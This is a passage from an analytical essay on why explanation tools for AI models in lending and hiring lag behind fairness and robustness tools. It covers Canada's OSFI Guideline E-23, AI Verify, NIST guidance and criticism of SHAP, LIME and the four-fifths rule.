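*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), sets rules for the models that banks and insurers use. Once it takes effect on 1 May 2027, these institutions should decide at the design stage how much explainability a model needs, have independent reviewers check that its outputs are "appropriately explainable", and pass explanations to the right people when they deploy it. The explainability requirement may vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers.

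Once a model is in use, OSFI expects institutions to set thresholds and to review the model again if one is breached. A bank could set such a threshold for explanations, but OSFI does not mention one. If retraining made a credit model's explanations less accurate without affecting its predictions, the bank's monitoring might not detect the change.

| Guide | Explainability | Fairness or robustness |
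|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | Calculate each input's contribution; prefer explainable models or record why not | Choose a fairness metric and monitor it against a limit; compare accuracy with and without noise in the data |
| NIST playbook | Use readable models where possible; test explanations, including with users | Use named fairness metrics; define acceptable differences and a response if the model exceeds them |
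| OSFI guideline | Set requirements at design; check them at review and deployment | Look for bias in data and outcomes; set performance thresholds that trigger a review |

None of the three guides gives a universal pass mark for fairness or robustness either. But each calls for organisations to set limits for at least one property of a model, though not for its explanations.

### Technical difficulty and the lack of an agreed score

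The AI Verify framework offers some support for the idea that explanation is too hard. It warns that explaining how a black-box model reached a particular output may be impossible, and suggests accountability and clear communication as alternatives. But people have still written explanation software, which was more common in Prem's review than software for any other specific issue.

Making a model robust is hard too, but a robustness tool only has to measure how robust the model is. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes software that alters the test data, for example by blurring images, and compares the model's accuracy before and after. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the tool has worked even though the model has done badly. An explanation tool has to produce the explanation itself, and its users often can't tell whether the result is right. Technical difficulty therefore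 accounts better for a shortage of trustworthy explanation tools than for a shortage of explanation tools overall.

Toolmakers have long had a simple number to use for bias. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, describes the four-fifths rule in US hiring guidelines from 1978. The rule divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is generally evidence that the hiring process has an adverse impact on the group with the lower rate.

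Suppose an employer selects 30% of applicants from one group and 50% from another. The ratio is

0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

This is below 0.8, which counts as evidence of adverse impact. The test fits in one line of code and works with any model because it uses only the outcomes.

No comparable number can establish that an explanation is adequate. For example, the first LIME surrogate matches the loan model's decision for all eight possible applicants but its score for only six, so the surrogate's accuracy is 100% if the lender counts decisions and 75% if the lender counts scores. The scores are also 100% accurate if the lender counts only the refused applicant and the three most similar profiles. None of these figures measures whether the applicant would understand the explanation.

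The lack of a standard can discourage investment. Patrick Hall, commenting on a draft of NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that organisations feared spending years and millions of dollars on explaining their models with a technique that regulators would reject or that would prove inaccurate. He asked NIST for ways to measure accuracy, because studies with human participants could be slow and difficult for smaller organisations.

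Software can calculate the usual fairness metrics from recorded decisions and outcomes, but there is usually no record of a large model's true reasons to compare an explanation with. Neither fairness nor explainability has a single agreed score. AI Verify's software calculates eight fairness metrics, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Researchers have proposed hundreds of measures of explanation quality.

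This conjecture fits the three guides better than the other four do. It also explains why a developer would find it easier to build a fairness test that people accept. It explains the shortage of courses less convincingly, because a course on reading charts of Shapley values doesn't need a pass mark.

### Different audiences and the cost of explaining

Papademas and colleagues write that explaining AI decisions often takes custom solutions, which are hard to turn into general software libraries. They are referring to differences between settings, but differences between audiences cause a similar problem.

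AI Verify's software has three explainability methods. The first, a partial dependence plot, shows how a model's average output changes as one input changes. In the loan model, the average score is 35 for the four profiles with low incomes and 75 for the four with high incomes. The second, accumulated local effects, adds up the changes in output over small steps in an input. The third uses Shapley values to show how inputs affect the model's predictions overall.

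These methods could help a developer or auditor see how much weight the lender's model gives to income. The lender would need different software that searches for counterfactuals to show the refused applicant what to change.

This problem may be made worse by who governance tools are designed for. Papademas and colleagues found that the trust marks in the OECD catalogue were mostly for data scientists, developers and business leaders, and rarely for policymakers or the public. A scheme designed for developers could easily leave out what an applicant needs.

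But fairness also depends on the setting. NIST suggests developing custom fairness metrics with affected communities, and AI Verify includes a step for consulting those communities on what fairness should mean. People have still created many fairness tools.

Some organisations have also written general procedures for explanation. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out a series of tasks in its *Summary of the tasks to undertake*, including choosing and delivering explanations for audiences that range from auditors to the people a decision affects. Organisations that use a black box can use the checklist for the ICO's *Task 3* to confirm that they have considered its risks and which interpretability tools would suit it. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of a change in the law. Finance also has its own checklist, *A Checklist for XAI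 in the Financial Sector*.

Because audiences differ, one software library can't meet every need. But these differences are a weak reason for a shortage of checklists, since a checklist can help an organisation choose an explanation without prescribing a particular one.

The amount of work required may matter more. Papademas and colleagues suggest that organisations put transparency first because they find it more feasible than making decisions understandable. Many of AI Verify's transparency steps require only a document, such as a privacy policy or a model card. A lender can write one privacy policy for all its applicants, but each refused applicant needs a separate explanation. If the lender refused 10,000 people a year and an employee spent two minutes checking each explanation, the checks would take about 333 hours a year.

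Software can produce the explanations much more cheaply, so most of the cost would come from making sure they are correct and useful. Papademas and colleagues give no cost figures, so their suggestion is plausible but untested. It is also mainly about what organisations choose to do, and would explain a shortage of tools only if developers build fewer when demand is low.

### Legal and public pressure

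Anti-discrimination rules seem to have influenced some products. Kaye and Dixon cite a 2019 study of 18 companies that sold algorithmic tests for screening job applicants. Three explicitly mentioned the four-fifths rule, and several claimed to test their models for bias and fix any they found.

However, the law also requires explanations, including for credit decisions in the US and the EU. Kaye and Dixon focused on tools from governments and international organisations and found that the overwhelming majority emphasised both fairness and explainability. This is evidence against the idea that policymakers care much less about explanation than about fairness.

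Similarly, OSFI's guideline discusses explainability more than fairness, which appears mainly as a concern about bias. Consultation respondents asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added it throughout the guideline. Public concern about bias also doesn't explain why robustness tools are so common.

Explanation rules often lack precision. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK, and found that many relied on coarse notions of what an explanation should be. They suggest this may be because policymakers treat explanations mainly as a way to manage risk, and because there is no consensus on what makes an explanation valid. They also warn that vague terms give whoever provides the explanation a lot of discretion.

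The GDPR's phrase "meaningful information" is too vague for a developer to build a test for it, unlike a numerical threshold such as a ratio of 0.8. Vague rules may therefore hinder explanation tools more than weak rules do.

Future counts of tools in the OECD catalogue could help test whether legal pressure matters. If the EU's new consumer credit rules lead developers to create tools, the catalogue should gain more tools for explaining credit decisions over the next few years. A similar increase in areas without new legal duties would suggest another cause.

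### Software built for older models

AI Verify shows how explanation tools can fall behind newer kinds of AI. Its software tests models that use tables or images, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit* describes these as tests for "traditional ML models". The framework was extended to generative AI in 2025, but its step for calculating each input's contribution still applies only to traditional AI.

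For a chatbot, the framework instead suggests choosing a model with openly available weights where possible and using techniques such as counterfactual prompts. For example, a lender might change one fact in a prompt and see whether the chatbot's answer changes. This is a reasonable test, but the lender would have to decide which facts to change and how many times to repeat each prompt.

Tests of robustness and harmful output are easier to adapt because they produce scores from the model's responses alone, even though nobody can interpret its internal workings. The framework suggests adding typos or synonyms to a chatbot's prompts and measuring how its performance changes. It also suggests using sets of prompts designed to provoke toxic answers about particular groups.

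Agents are even harder to explain with older methods. Suppose a lender's agent reads an applicant's bank statements, looks up the employer online and then recommends a refusal. A chart of input contributions has no obvious way to represent the web search or the agent's decision to do one. A record of the agent's steps would be more useful, though it may not show why the agent took them. NIST includes such audit logs in its advice on explainability.

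The move to general-purpose models can't have caused the whole gap, and more likely widened an existing one. Prem's lists showed a lack of procedures for explainability using references collected by 2019, before chatbots were in wide use. Fairness tools have also had to adapt, since five of AI Verify's eleven fairness steps apply only to traditional AI.

### Why more tools can make governance worse

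Kaye and Dixon reviewed 18 governance tools in detail. Seven mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that researchers had criticised: SHAP, LIME and automated versions of the four-fifths rule. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, Kaye called these measures "faulty AI fixes". Kaye and Dixon also found at least 12 entries in the OECD catalogue that promoted or mentioned such measures.

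Kaye and Dixon criticize both the accuracy of SHAP and LIME and the way people use them. The two methods spread quickly, partly because widely available documentation makes them easy to learn. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not correctly describe what the values meant, and some trusted the tools because they were popular.

The 38% figure is a reason for caution, but it doesn't measure how many tools are harmful. The sample was only eighteen selected tools, and a tool could count as problematic just for mentioning a measure. The second limitation matters for tools like NIST's playbook, whose references include the original papers on LIME and SHAP but also one on how to fool both methods.

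Kaye and Dixon make a stronger case about the four-fifths rule, which developers have built into software for uses outside hiring and in countries where the US guidelines do not apply. Kaye told Hendrix that AI Verify had at some point included an IBM algorithm based on the rule and meant to remove disparate impact.

Even in US hiring, the ratio was never meant to be the only test of adverse impact. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can still count as adverse impact, and larger ones may not. In 2023, the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission called the rule "a check" that investigators use at the start.

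Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications from each of two groups and approves 50% of one and 41% of the other. The ratio is 0.82, so the lender passes, even though it approved 900 fewer people from the second group. An employer that selects 5 of 10 people from one group and 3 of 10 from another has a ratio of 0.6 and fails, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The ratio can also miss discrimination against people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose a lender receives 100 loan applications each from white men, white women, black men and black women. It approves 20 from white men, 80 from white women, 80 from black men and 20 from black women. Men and women have the same approval rate, as do black and white applicants, so both ratios are 1. But black women are a quarter as likely as black men to get a loan. Researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering".

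A simple score makes tools easier to build, but it also makes a bad test easier to spread. If regulators accepted any explanation with 95% fidelity, developers would probably produce many tools to calculate fidelity. A lender could then choose the definition of fidelity that gave its explanations the highest score, as the LIME example shows.

Adding explainability tools therefore does not necessarily improve governance. A lender could run all three of AI Verify's explanation methods, file the charts and complete the check without explaining its decisions to the applicants it refused. More methods would also give a dishonest lender more explanations to choose from.

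### The case for adding them anyway

Organisations will keep producing explanations whether or not good tools exist, because laws require them and customers demand them. Papademas and colleagues warn that, without established procedures, organisations may rely on ad hoc methods or leave the work entirely to technical teams. A lender's engineers might then choose a reference profile because it is the software's default, without considering what a refused applicant needs to know.

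Shared tools can also spread the cost of testing. A small lender may not be able to afford a study of whether its applicants understand their refusal letters. If a regulator or trade body tested one template with several hundred people, many lenders could use it. Each lender would still have to check that the reasons it put in the template were true of its own model.

Publishing a tool also lets outsiders find its faults. According to Kaye, the OECD acknowledged the problems after the World Privacy Forum's review and talked about improving the documentation in its catalogue. Methods that each company developed privately would be much harder to criticise.

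These arguments support adding procedures, training and ways to test explanations more than adding another attribution library. Papademas and colleagues call for benchmarks for explanation methods and more guidance at the design stage, and they want organisations to invest in training. Teaching loan officers what a Shapley value does and doesn't show, for example, might prevent some of the misunderstandings that Kaye and Dixon describe.

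Kaye and Dixon want tools to come with the results of any quality tests, instructions on when and when not to use them, and an estimate of the cost. For software that calculates Shapley values, the instructions could include a warning about the choice of reference profile.

They also point to Chile, where government agencies that buy AI systems are supposed to choose suitable fairness metrics themselves and then work out the details with the seller. A financial regulator could similarly specify which comparison lenders must use when explaining to applicants why they were refused.
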